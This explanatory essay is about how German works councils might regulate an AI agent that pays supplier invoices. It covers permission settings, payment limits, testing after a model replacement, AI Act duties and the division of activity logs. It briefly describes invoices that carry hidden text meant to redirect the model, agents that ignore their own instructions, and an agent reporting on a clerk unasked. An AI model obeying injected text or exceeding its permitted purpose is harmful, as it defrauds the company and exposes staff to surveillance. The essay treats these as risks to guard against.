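Suppose twelve clerks check and pay about 400 suppliers' invoices a day, and their employer wants an AI agent to take over the simple ones. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus*, a project on how works councils can help shape algorithmic systems, distinguishes between assistance and delegation. A chatbot that explains an invoice to a clerk would be assistance, while the invoice agent would be delegation because it would pay most of its invoices without a clerk looking at them. The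 project suggests that works councils add checklists and a moderated discussion of the system's specification to their usual methods. For the invoice agent, that discussion could produce an annex.

### The annex and its settings

In the style of the German agreements, the annex might read:

1. Purpose: The agent compares suppliers' invoices with orders and deliveries, pays those that match and passes the others to a clerk. The company does not use it for anything else.
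2. Data fields: The agent reads the supplier's number and registered bank account, the invoice number, date, due date, amount and tax, the order number, the quantities ordered and delivered, and the user name of the clerk responsible.
3. Programs: In the accounting program, the agent may read these fields, enter payments and put invoices on hold. In the mail program, it may send messages from its own address. The company gives it no other programs.
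4. Payment limit: The agent pays invoices of up to €2,000 without approval. A clerk must approve larger payments.
5. Recipients: The agent sends messages only to the twelve clerks and their team leader.
6. Off switch: Any of these thirteen people may stop the agent at any time.

Separate clauses would cover the activity log and the evaluation ban.

The company should give the agent a user account of its own. An agent that works through a clerk's account has all of that clerk's rights, and the company cannot reduce them without also restricting the clerk. With a separate account, most of the annex becomes a list of settings:

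| Line | Setting | Test for the works council |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None that covers the whole line | Read the agent's standing instructions |
| Data fields | Read rights of the agent's account | Log in with the account and try to open other records |
| Programs | List of permitted tools, with everything else blocked | Compare the list with the annex |
| Payment limit | Accounting program holds larger payments until a clerk approves | Submit a test invoice for €2,001 |
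| Recipients | List of permitted addresses in the mail program | Try to send a message to another address |
| Off switch | A button that blocks the agent's account | Press it during a test run |

These settings belong in the accounting and mail programs, not in the agent's instructions. A company can instruct an agent never to pay more than €2,000, but the model may not follow the instruction. A fraudster can also hide text in an invoice that changes what the model does. The accounting program can refuse the payment whatever the model outputs. The 1983 telephone agreement worked the same way when it ruled out recording incoming calls.

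### Testing each line

The list of data fields is easy to check, but it doesn't cover everything the agent sees, because the agent has to read the invoice itself, which can contain anything the supplier wrote. A temporary employment agency's invoice may show how many hours each worker did, and a training company's may name the employees who attended a course. The annex could require that invoices from such suppliers go straight to a clerk.

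The list of programs is the strongest limit, provided it names actions as well as programs. An entry for "accounting program" alone would let the agent change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that company guidelines list either the permitted or the forbidden AI tools. For an agent, only a list of permitted tools is safe, because nobody can think of every tool to forbid. Some tools would make the rest of the list pointless, since an agent with a web browser can use any website, and one that can run its own code can do much of what other programs do. If the agent can pass work to a second agent, the second agent's rights belong in the annex too.

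A payment limit works only if nobody can split a payment. A supplier could split a €5,400 bill into three €1,800 invoices, and the agent would pay all three without approval. A further limit of €2,000 per supplier per day would stop this. The company also needs a limit on the daily total. If 60 of the 400 invoices need approval, the other 340 could total up to €680,000 in a day.

The approval step depends on how much time the clerks have. If a proper check takes five minutes, 60 approvals take five hours. If a company allows one clerk an hour for them, the clerk has one minute per check, and most clerks would soon approve everything. The annex should therefore state the number of approvals expected each day and the working time set aside for them.

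The off switch has a similar weakness, because blocking the agent's account stops new payments but does not bring back money already sent to the bank. The accounting program could collect the agent's payments and release them once a day, so that clerks have a few hours to remove one. Someone also has to take over the agent's work when it is stopped. At five minutes each, 400 invoices take about 33 hours, which twelve clerks can manage in a day. If the company has reduced the team to three because the agent does the rest, stopping the agent means not paying suppliers, so nobody will want to stop it. A works council could ask for a practice run without the agent every few months.

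### Permitted tools, forbidden purpose

In October, the team leader writes to the agent: "Go through the invoices you put on hold last quarter and send me the number for each clerk." The agent reads the invoices and the clerks' user names, both on the list of data fields. It uses only the accounting and mail programs, pays nothing, and sends the result to the team leader, who is a permitted recipient. The team leader now has a ranking of twelve people by number of problem invoices. The ranking is also unfair, since a clerk who handles a supplier with chaotic bookkeeping will come last.

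All the technical limits worked as agreed, but the company broke the first line of the annex. The works council would find nothing wrong if it compared the settings with the annex the next day. If the annex had said only "invoice processing", the team leader could even argue that this includes finding the source of errors.

No setting can enforce the purpose line, but the company can withhold the information that a forbidden use would require. The agent needs the clerks' user names only to address its questions. If it sends the questions to a shared mailbox instead, the annex can drop the user name from the list of data fields, and the agent can no longer connect invoices with clerks. The team leader probably does not need messages about single invoices either, so the company can remove the team leader from the list of recipients.

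The company can also limit how people start the agent. The agent could run only when a new invoice arrives and accept questions about only one invoice at a time. A clerk could still ask why the agent had held an invoice, but nobody could ask it to analyse a whole quarter. The older agreements used a closed list of reports, and the equivalent for the agent is a closed list of outputs: a payment, a hold or a question about a single invoice. If the product cannot refuse other requests, the works council should know that before it signs.

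The agent's standing instructions, which the company writes once for all tasks, also belong in the annex. The works council can read them without seeing anything a clerk typed, which avoids the problem of checking prompts.

This still does not stop the team leader from opening the accounting program and counting the held invoices by hand, so the accounting program's own agreement has to cover that. The purpose line is still useful in court, as the purpose of the refuse trucks' GPS system was in Norway.

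### When the supplier changes the model

The works council approves the agent in March, and in June the software supplier replaces the model behind it. The screens, data fields and programs stay the same. In March the agent held an invoice for 100 boxes when only 98 had been delivered, but in June it pays such an invoice in full.

This change would pass the MyHR agreement's test for updates, because the functions stay the same and the new model processes no additional personal data. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend that a framework agreement set criteria for which changes require involving the works council again, with exceptions for minor ones such as bug fixes, but they leave the criteria to the negotiators. They also suggest limiting an agreement's duration and combining the limit with an evaluation. That would help with slow changes but not with a new model introduced a few weeks after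 the last evaluation.

A better criterion is whether the agent still gives the right results. The company can run the new model on old invoices that clerks have already decided, with payments switched off, and look at every case where the results differ. If the model makes no mistakes on 200 invoices chosen at random, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or six mistakes a day at 400 invoices a day. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a test without mistakes is three divided by the number of cases. A test on 3,000 invoices would bring it down to 0.1 per cent, or about two mistakes in a working week. The company receives that many invoices in eight days, so it should have enough old ones.

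A random sample will contain few attempts at fraud, so the test also needs traps, such as a duplicate invoice, a changed bank account, instructions hidden in the text and a request to rank the clerks.

The annex could then deal with changes according to who makes them:

- If the supplier fixes a fault without changing the model, the company informs the works council.
- If the supplier changes the model, the payment limit drops to zero until the company has repeated the test and shown the works council the results. The agent can still propose payments, but a clerk must approve each one.
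- If the company wants to change the tools, data fields, limits or standing instructions, the works council votes on a new version of the annex.

A payment limit of zero also works when the company cannot refuse the new model. It creates about 33 hours of approval work a day, so management has a good reason to finish the test quickly.

The works council can also ask the employer to buy only from a supplier that promises in the purchase contract to give advance notice of new models, and preferably also keeps the old version available for some weeks. Repeating the test every month would catch some unannounced changes.

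A works council may not be able to insist on all this. Under Luther's criterion for updates, the new model would probably not need fresh consent, because paying the wrong invoices does not involve monitoring anyone more closely. The test and the payment limit would then need the employer's agreement, although an employer worried about fraud has its own reasons to accept them. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the works council can still ask for information about changes to AI systems, since it has a legal duty to check that the employer keeps to its agreements.

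### What Article 26 of the AI Act adds

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act also regulates deployers, but only those using high-risk systems. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose. According to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, this is the use that the system's supplier describes in its instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 26 would not apply to the agent as the annex describes it.

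Small changes could bring the agent under the high-risk rules. If the agent gave difficult invoices to the clerks who had solved such cases fastest, this would probably count as assigning tasks on the basis of personal behaviour. Assigning them in turn or by supplier would avoid this.

The team leader's ranking is a risk for the company too, because assessing employees' performance is also on the list. Gehrmann and colleagues warn that an employer that uses a general AI product for a high-risk purpose can legally become its "provider" and take on a manufacturer's much heavier duties. One forbidden request probably does not change a system's purpose, but a monthly ranking might. Having the team leader still write the appraisals would not help. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences how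 managers evaluate workers, even when a manager formally makes the decision.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system. If the invoice agent passed error counts to a personnel agent that drafts appraisals, the company could not treat the invoice agent as a harmless bookkeeping tool. Parts that are separate and do not feed into the decision can remain exempt. The employer therefore also has a good reason to keep the list of programs short.

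For high-risk systems, the text in the European Commission's *Article 26* covers some of the same ground as a works agreement:

| Deployer's duty | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the supplier's instructions | A narrower purpose than the supplier's |
| Give human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it | Number of cases and working time per person |
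| Monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities if it may present a risk | Who may press the off switch, and who takes over the work |
| Inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using it at work | Consent, and new consent after certain changes |

Article 26 also requires deployers to store logs. It expressly leaves them free to organise their own resources for oversight, so the Act requires a competent person but sets no limit on how many invoices that person may have to check in an hour, which a workplace agreement can do.

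None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, which include employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

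Systems already in use before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A new model could well count as a significant change, so a company that relies on this exception would have to examine each model replacement. The AI Act already requires the company with the invoice agent to take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, although the 2026 amendment softened this duty.

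The duty to inform workers' representatives is weaker than the German veto. Law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024) finds it unclear whether the duty creates a separate obligation or only refers to existing national rules. The Act does not replace those rules, because Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better. A German works council can therefore refuse a monitoring system that meets every requirement of Article 26, and it doesn't have to wait until December 2027 to do so.

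### Where the comparison with older software breaks down

A works agreement binds the employer, not the AI agent. The telephone system in 1983 was not bound either, but it did the same thing every time, whereas an agent can reach a result in many ways.

The employer cannot promise how the agent will behave, so it should promise limits on what the company makes it possible for the agent to do. A promise that "the agent's account cannot open personnel files" gives the works council something to enforce, while "the agent handles personal data with care" gives it little. If the account can open the files, the company has broken the agreement even if the agent never opens them, and the works council can go to court before anyone suffers harm. An agent may still do something harmful through steps that the annex allows. The agreement should oblige the employer to stop the agent and change the settings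 when this happens, because otherwise the employer could say that it had kept every promise.

The second weakness is harder to fix, because a works council represents only employees. Suppose the purchasing manager has the agent pay small suppliers two weeks late because they rarely complain. This costs the suppliers money but not the clerks. The works council may dislike this, but its veto over monitoring gives it no say in when the company pays its bills. It may not even want to help if the suppliers' complaints would make the clerks look bad.

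Some of the settings protect outsiders anyway. A low payment limit reduces fraud, and an off switch stops mistakes of every kind. Suppliers can also sue for their money. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from Austria's telecoms regulator, RTR, describes the AI Act's right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk decisions, but late payment of an ordinary invoice would not qualify. A company that wanted to protect its suppliers could let an outside auditor inspect the same annex and settings. The auditor would still have no legal right to say no before the system starts, which is what makes German agreements effective.

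Finally, the older agreements regulate a named product, but the company may replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or user account while keeping the name. The annex could name the account instead. The account's rights stay the same whichever model the supplier uses, and an administrator can show them to the works council at any time. If the agent starts other agents to help with a task, they should work through the same account so that none of them gains additional rights. This solves the problem of the changing product for access and payments, but the company still has to keep repeating the test on old invoices to see whether a new model checks them properly.

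## Agent logs, deletion periods and the ban on judging individuals

Testing a model on old invoices shows how it is likely to behave, but the company needs an activity log to find out what the agent did on a given day. The log records what the agent did, when and at which employee's request, so it also holds data about those employees.

Older agreements protected employees largely by requiring employers to keep few records and delete them early. A bank that overwrites its telephone data after five days cannot use it to compare staff over a year. But if the bank deleted an AI agent's logs that quickly, it could not check them when a supplier complained a month later about a missing payment.

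### What the log reveals about a clerk

Suppose the twelve clerks now give the invoice agent its tasks, instead of letting it start by itself. A task might be to compare an invoice with an order, ask a supplier for a missing number or prepare a payment. If each clerk gives it 40 tasks a day, the log grows by 480 entries a day. Over six months, or 130 working days, it grows by 62,400 entries, or 5,200 per clerk.

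One entry might contain:

| Field | Why the company needs it | What it reveals about the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's user name | To ask about the task | Whose work the other fields describe |
| Instruction at 9:14:05 | To check whether the agent did what the clerk asked | What the clerk wanted, and sometimes what the clerk did not know |
| Programs opened and data read | To detect access that the annex forbids | Very little |
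| Result at 9:14:40 | To find the agent's mistakes | Very little |
| Clerk's approval at 9:14:52 | To show that a person checked the result | A check that took 12 seconds |

A manager who sorts the entries by name and time can see when each clerk starts and stops work, how long their breaks last and how many tasks they complete in an hour. The manager can also calculate an error rate by counting the corrected instructions.

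Such figures become stronger evidence as the log gets longer. Suppose that after two weeks, 16 of one clerk's 400 tasks have needed correction (4 per cent) and 20 of another's 400 (5 per cent). Two equally careful clerks would differ by at least that much about half the time. If the rates stay the same for six months, the totals are 208 and 260 out of 5,200. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Deleting the entries after two weeks therefore leaves a manager who ignores the evaluation ban with much less evidence for a ranking. Even the longer log can't show why the clerks differ, since one may have worse suppliers.

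A log this detailed may also be unlawful, even if the works council agrees to it. In the 2017 insurer case, the Federal Labour Court objected to the permanent recording of nearly every step of the clerks' work. A clerk who does almost everything through the agent leaves a similar record. The employer can argue that it is monitoring the agent, not the clerk, but that is hard to believe as long as every entry includes the clerk's name.

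### The six-month minimum in the AI Act

Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act makes short deletion periods harder to agree on. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. According to the text reproduced in rgpd.com's *Article 26*, deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

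The invoice agent is not high-risk under the annex, so the company and the works council can agree to delete its log after two weeks. But using an agent to judge clerks is high-risk, so an employer that does this would also have to keep the agent's log for longer.

A works agreement probably can't let a company delete a high-risk agent's logs before six months, because under the casino ruling the two sides can't override a legal duty to store records. The Act sets no maximum, so they can set one themselves, and could require deletion the day after the six months end.

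It is less clear how the six months fit with the GDPR. Under its storage limit, which Thieltges quotes, data may identify people only for as long as the purpose requires. An employer could argue that the AI Act itself creates the need to keep the names. A works council could reply that supervising an agent requires a record of its steps, not of who was using it. No court has had to decide this, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

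The wording of the GDPR suggests a way to satisfy both laws, because it limits only how long data may identify a person. A company could keep the log for six months if the log stopped identifying the clerk after two weeks. But a company that deletes names from a finished log may be accused of not having kept it, so it is safer to have the agent record a code instead of a name from the start.

The employer's copy of the logs may not be the only one. Under Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the company that built a high-risk system must also keep any logs under its control, and the works agreement does not bind that company. Thieltges quotes a wholesale company's 2017 agreement on its editorial planning software, under which contractors may store the data only in encrypted form that they cannot read, and the works council may inspect the contract.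 An AI supplier usually has to read an instruction to carry it out, so encryption can't keep all the data from it. The purchase contract therefore has to set the supplier's deletion period, and the works council needs the same right to inspect that contract.

Many mid-sized companies have retention policies but cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A works council can test both points in a few minutes by asking an administrator to try to open one log entry from yesterday and one that should already have been deleted.

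### Dividing the log

If an invoice is due after 30 days and the supplier sends a reminder two weeks later, the company hears of a missing payment about 45 days after the agent's mistake. By then it needs to know what the agent did, but not when the clerk went to lunch. So the parts of the log can have different deletion periods, as the sound recording and the transcript do in GDD's model agreement:

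| Part of the log | Contents | Who may open it | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's record | Task and invoice numbers, model version, programs and data used, result | Accounts and IT staff, works council | After six months |
| Clerk's record | Task number, clerk's code, times, text of the instruction | Two named people, on a written suspicion | After two weeks |
| Key | List linking codes to names | Employer and works council together | After two weeks |
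| Access record | Who opened a clerk's record, when and why | Works council and the clerk concerned | After one year |

The company would then hold at most about 4,800 entries on its clerks instead of 62,400. A land transport company agreed to a similar division in 2018, storing the data for checks and analysis separately from the data its administrators need for daily operations. Thieltges criticises the agreement for not specifying which data belong to which part. An annex on an agent should therefore list the part to which each field belongs.

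Keeping the agent's record longer than the clerk's instructions makes some mistakes impossible to explain. Suppose the agent pays €5,400 instead of €4,500, and the company notices after 45 days, when the instruction has been deleted. The record shows the payment, but nobody can tell whether the clerk typed the wrong amount or the agent misread the right one. Fixed commands would help. If clerks choose "compare", "hold" or "prepare payment" and enter the amount in a field, the agent's record can include the command and the amount without any of the clerk's own words. But the company would lose some of the flexibility it probably bought the agent for.

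Some names still have to stay in the logs. IAPP notes that proof of human oversight includes a named reviewer, and that an organisation chart does not prove it. With 60 payments a day above the €2,000 limit, the accounting program would collect 7,800 approvals in six months, each with a clerk's name. The postal company's rule would suit these approvals, since it allows user IDs to be used only to find the person responsible in a single case. The company's agreement also bars performance reports that show the ID unless the works council expressly agrees.

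### Codes and a shared key

In the clerk's record, the company can replace each name with a code such as K07 and encrypt the list that links codes to names. The employer and the works council each hold part of the key. Cutting the key in half would show each side half of it, so a better method uses a random number. Suppose the key is 4829. The works council receives a random number, 7316, and the employer receives 7513. The two numbers add up to 14829, and the last four digits are the key. Either number alone fits every possible key equally well, so neither side learns anything about the key from its own part. Real keys are much longer, but software can split them in the same way.

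Codes conceal people's identities less well in a team of twelve than in a large company. If the code K07 has no entries for a week in August and only one clerk was on holiday, everyone in the office knows who K07 is. Changing the codes every week would stop a manager from using this to identify the clerk's entries in other weeks. But the company would then need the key to notice that the same person's payments keep going wrong, which can be a sign of fraud or poor training. The text of an instruction can also identify a clerk. The entries remain personal data under the GDPR because someone can still decode them, so they need a deletion period.

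A shared key also takes time to use. If money goes to a fraudster on a Friday evening, the company cannot wait for the works council's next meeting. The council could name deputies who must respond within a few hours, and a notary could hold a sealed copy of the council's part of the key in case the council refuses to use it without good reason.

### Access on suspicion, and group figures

Several agreements already limit when an employer may open such records. Thieltges quotes a public authority's 2014 agreement that allows checks of log data only for security, repairs or audits, or on a well-founded suspicion of a breach of duty, and only if the staff council agrees. The Bochum draft by Ranft and Wannöffel requires the works council to take part in every check. For sound recordings that a company keeps for a few days, GDD recommends that two people open them together, only for a good reason,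 and that each access be logged.

Waiting for a suspicion is a poor way to supervise an agent, because the agent can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone complains. The company can instead check random tasks in the agent's record, which contains no names, as often as it likes. If the agent gets one task in a hundred wrong, a random sample of 200 tasks has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. The company then needs the clerk's record only for the tasks that went wrong.

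A minimum group size is useful for reports on how the team uses the agent, but not for tracing a single mistake. With fixed groups of at least seven, the twelve clerks form one group, because two groups would need fourteen people. The team leader can see that the team corrected 4 per cent of its tasks, but not that three new clerks made most of the corrections and need training. The software could show each clerk only their own figure, so that those three could ask for training.

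### What Microsoft 365 allows

Whether a company can divide a log like this depends on the product. *Die wunderbare Welt von Microsoft* (Fritsch, 2025), a guide for works councils from the Austrian union GPA, explains what Microsoft 365 records and who can see it. Fritsch is writing as a union adviser, not for Microsoft, and Microsoft changes its products often, so a works council should ask an administrator to show it the current settings.

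The usage reports in the administrators' section hide names by default, but the audit log in Purview, Microsoft's security and compliance software, shows what named users did. An agreement that mentions only the usage reports would therefore miss the more revealing source. According to Fritsch, the component that connects data across Microsoft 365 collects data all the time, and a customer can only block the display of the analyses. Employees' protection then depends on who has access to the data and when the company deletes it.

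Two functions fit the rules on access fairly well. Administrators can receive a role that expires after at most eight hours, which suits inspections prompted by a suspicion. One agreement also gives the works council its own account, with read-only access to the company's whole live system and a tool for tracing administrators' actions. If that access includes the content of messages, the council should keep access only to the settings and administrators' actions, because otherwise the council as well as the employer could observe employees.

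Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence, eDiscovery, can also override a deletion period, because it lets authorised staff freeze material for a court case as they found it. An agreement should require the employer to tell the works council about every freeze, give a reason and set an end date.

### When the agent reports on staff unasked

The older evaluation bans were written for cases where a manager runs a report, but an agent can produce one without being asked. Suppose the invoice agent sends the team leader a list of unfinished work every Friday, and one week it adds the name of a clerk who is holding up 19 of the 31 invoices. The team leader did not ask for this information, and the company has not judged anyone.

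A ban on using data to judge employees applies only if the team leader acts on the message. The Bochum draft goes further and also forbids automated processing of data to compare or measure employees' performance. The employer could still say that the agent was trying to clear a backlog. A clause limiting what the agent may output would be easier to apply. The agent could tell the team leader how many invoices are waiting and for how long, and send a reminder to the clerk concerned, but it could not name or single out an employee to anyone but that employee. The team leader would then learn later that a clerk was overloaded, unless the clerk said so.

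Some security software already works this way. Purview classifies the content of emails, chats and files and raises an alarm when it finds what the company's rules treat as a threat, from insulting language to bribery. It can also pick out employees who are about to leave and check whether they have downloaded or printed a lot. Companies have good reason to look for data theft, but Fritsch objects that these checks place everyone who resigns under suspicion. An evaluation ban that names only the invoice agent would not cover such alerts.

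Under a publishing company's 2017 agreement, anyone who obtains log information they should not see must keep it to themselves. If an agent sends such information to a team leader, the team leader should also have to tell the works council, because otherwise nobody will correct the setting and the agent will send the same message the next Friday.

### When use of the agent becomes the measure

A company that pays for an agent wants its staff to use it. A manager may start to expect each clerk to give the agent 40 tasks a day. A clerk who gives it 25 then looks reluctant to use it, even if she had good reason to check the difficult invoices by hand. Clerks who know that the company counts tasks can also split one task into two, which makes the count a poor measure of the clerks and the log an unreliable record of the agent's work.

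Under the SharePoint agreement of 2013, employees must not suffer any disadvantage from using or not using voluntary functions. GDD's model agreement protects employees who refuse transcription in the same way. Such clauses no longer help if the employer makes the agent compulsory. An agreement would then have to keep the number of tasks, the pace and the cost per clerk out of targets, appraisals and pay talks. If the supplier charges by use, the company still has to allocate the cost, but a total for the department is enough, as it was in the telephone agreement of 2000.

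Ordinary performance figures can also become misleading, even if nobody opens the agent's log. Suppose clerks make mistakes on 1 per cent of simple invoices and 10 per cent of difficult ones. With 340 simple and 60 difficult invoices a day, their error rate is 2.35 per cent. If the agent takes over all the simple ones, their error rate rises to 10 per cent, although every clerk works as well as before. An agreement could forbid comparing clerks' figures with those from before the agent was introduced, or with the agent's own error rate.

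### What an employee can do after a breach

Suppose a clerk receives a poor appraisal in November for "hasty checks", a criticism that could come only from the approval times in the log. Under the GDPR, the clerk can ask the employer what data it holds. A public authority's 2014 agreement goes further and requires the answer to include the purpose and time of each use. If the team leader looked at the log entries in October, the entries have since been deleted, but the access record still shows who opened them. The access record therefore needs a longer deletion period than the entries.

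Under the GDPR, an employee who learns of the breach in time can ask the employer to keep entries needed for a legal claim. The system should therefore notify clerks whenever someone opens their record. The company could delay a notice that would warn a suspected fraudster if the works council consents.

Under the Bochum draft, the clerk can also complain that an AI system has caused a specific disadvantage. The joint AI commission helps examine the complaint, and the company must correct any breach it finds. If the agreement requires the reversal of measures based on forbidden data, the clerk can demand a new appraisal. Thieltges notes that the works council cannot itself discipline the manager, but that a manager who knowingly misuses the system may be breaching the employment contract, and the employer can act on that. The clerk may have a claim for damages under the civil code as well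 as the GDPR, but the €200 awarded in the Workday case suggests the amount would be small.

One agreement that Fritsch quotes requires several steps before any sanction. The IT department and the employee first look for the cause of the apparent misconduct, and a works council member may join them. The manager learns of it only if the employee is clearly at fault and the cause is not technical. They then meet to agree on a remedy, such as training. If the same thing happens again within six months, they repeat the process, and the employer may take disciplinary action only after that. The employer may skip these steps in emergencies, such as a serious threat to its systems or a suspected crime, but it must not use anything it discovers by accident about other matters. This procedure fits agents well, because a faulty update may cause what looks like an employee's carelessness.

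In a dismissal for fraud, a German court would probably use the log entries even if the employer had opened them in breach of the agreement, as happened with the badge records in the foundry case. The shared key protects employees better here than a ban on evidence, because the employer cannot read the names without persuading the works council, the notary or a court to release the other half of the key.

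The log can also help the clerk. Someone accused of approving a payment to the wrong account might be able to show from the agent's log that the account number changed after the approval. Clerks should therefore have the right to see the log of their own tasks for the full six months, whether or not the company suspects them of something.
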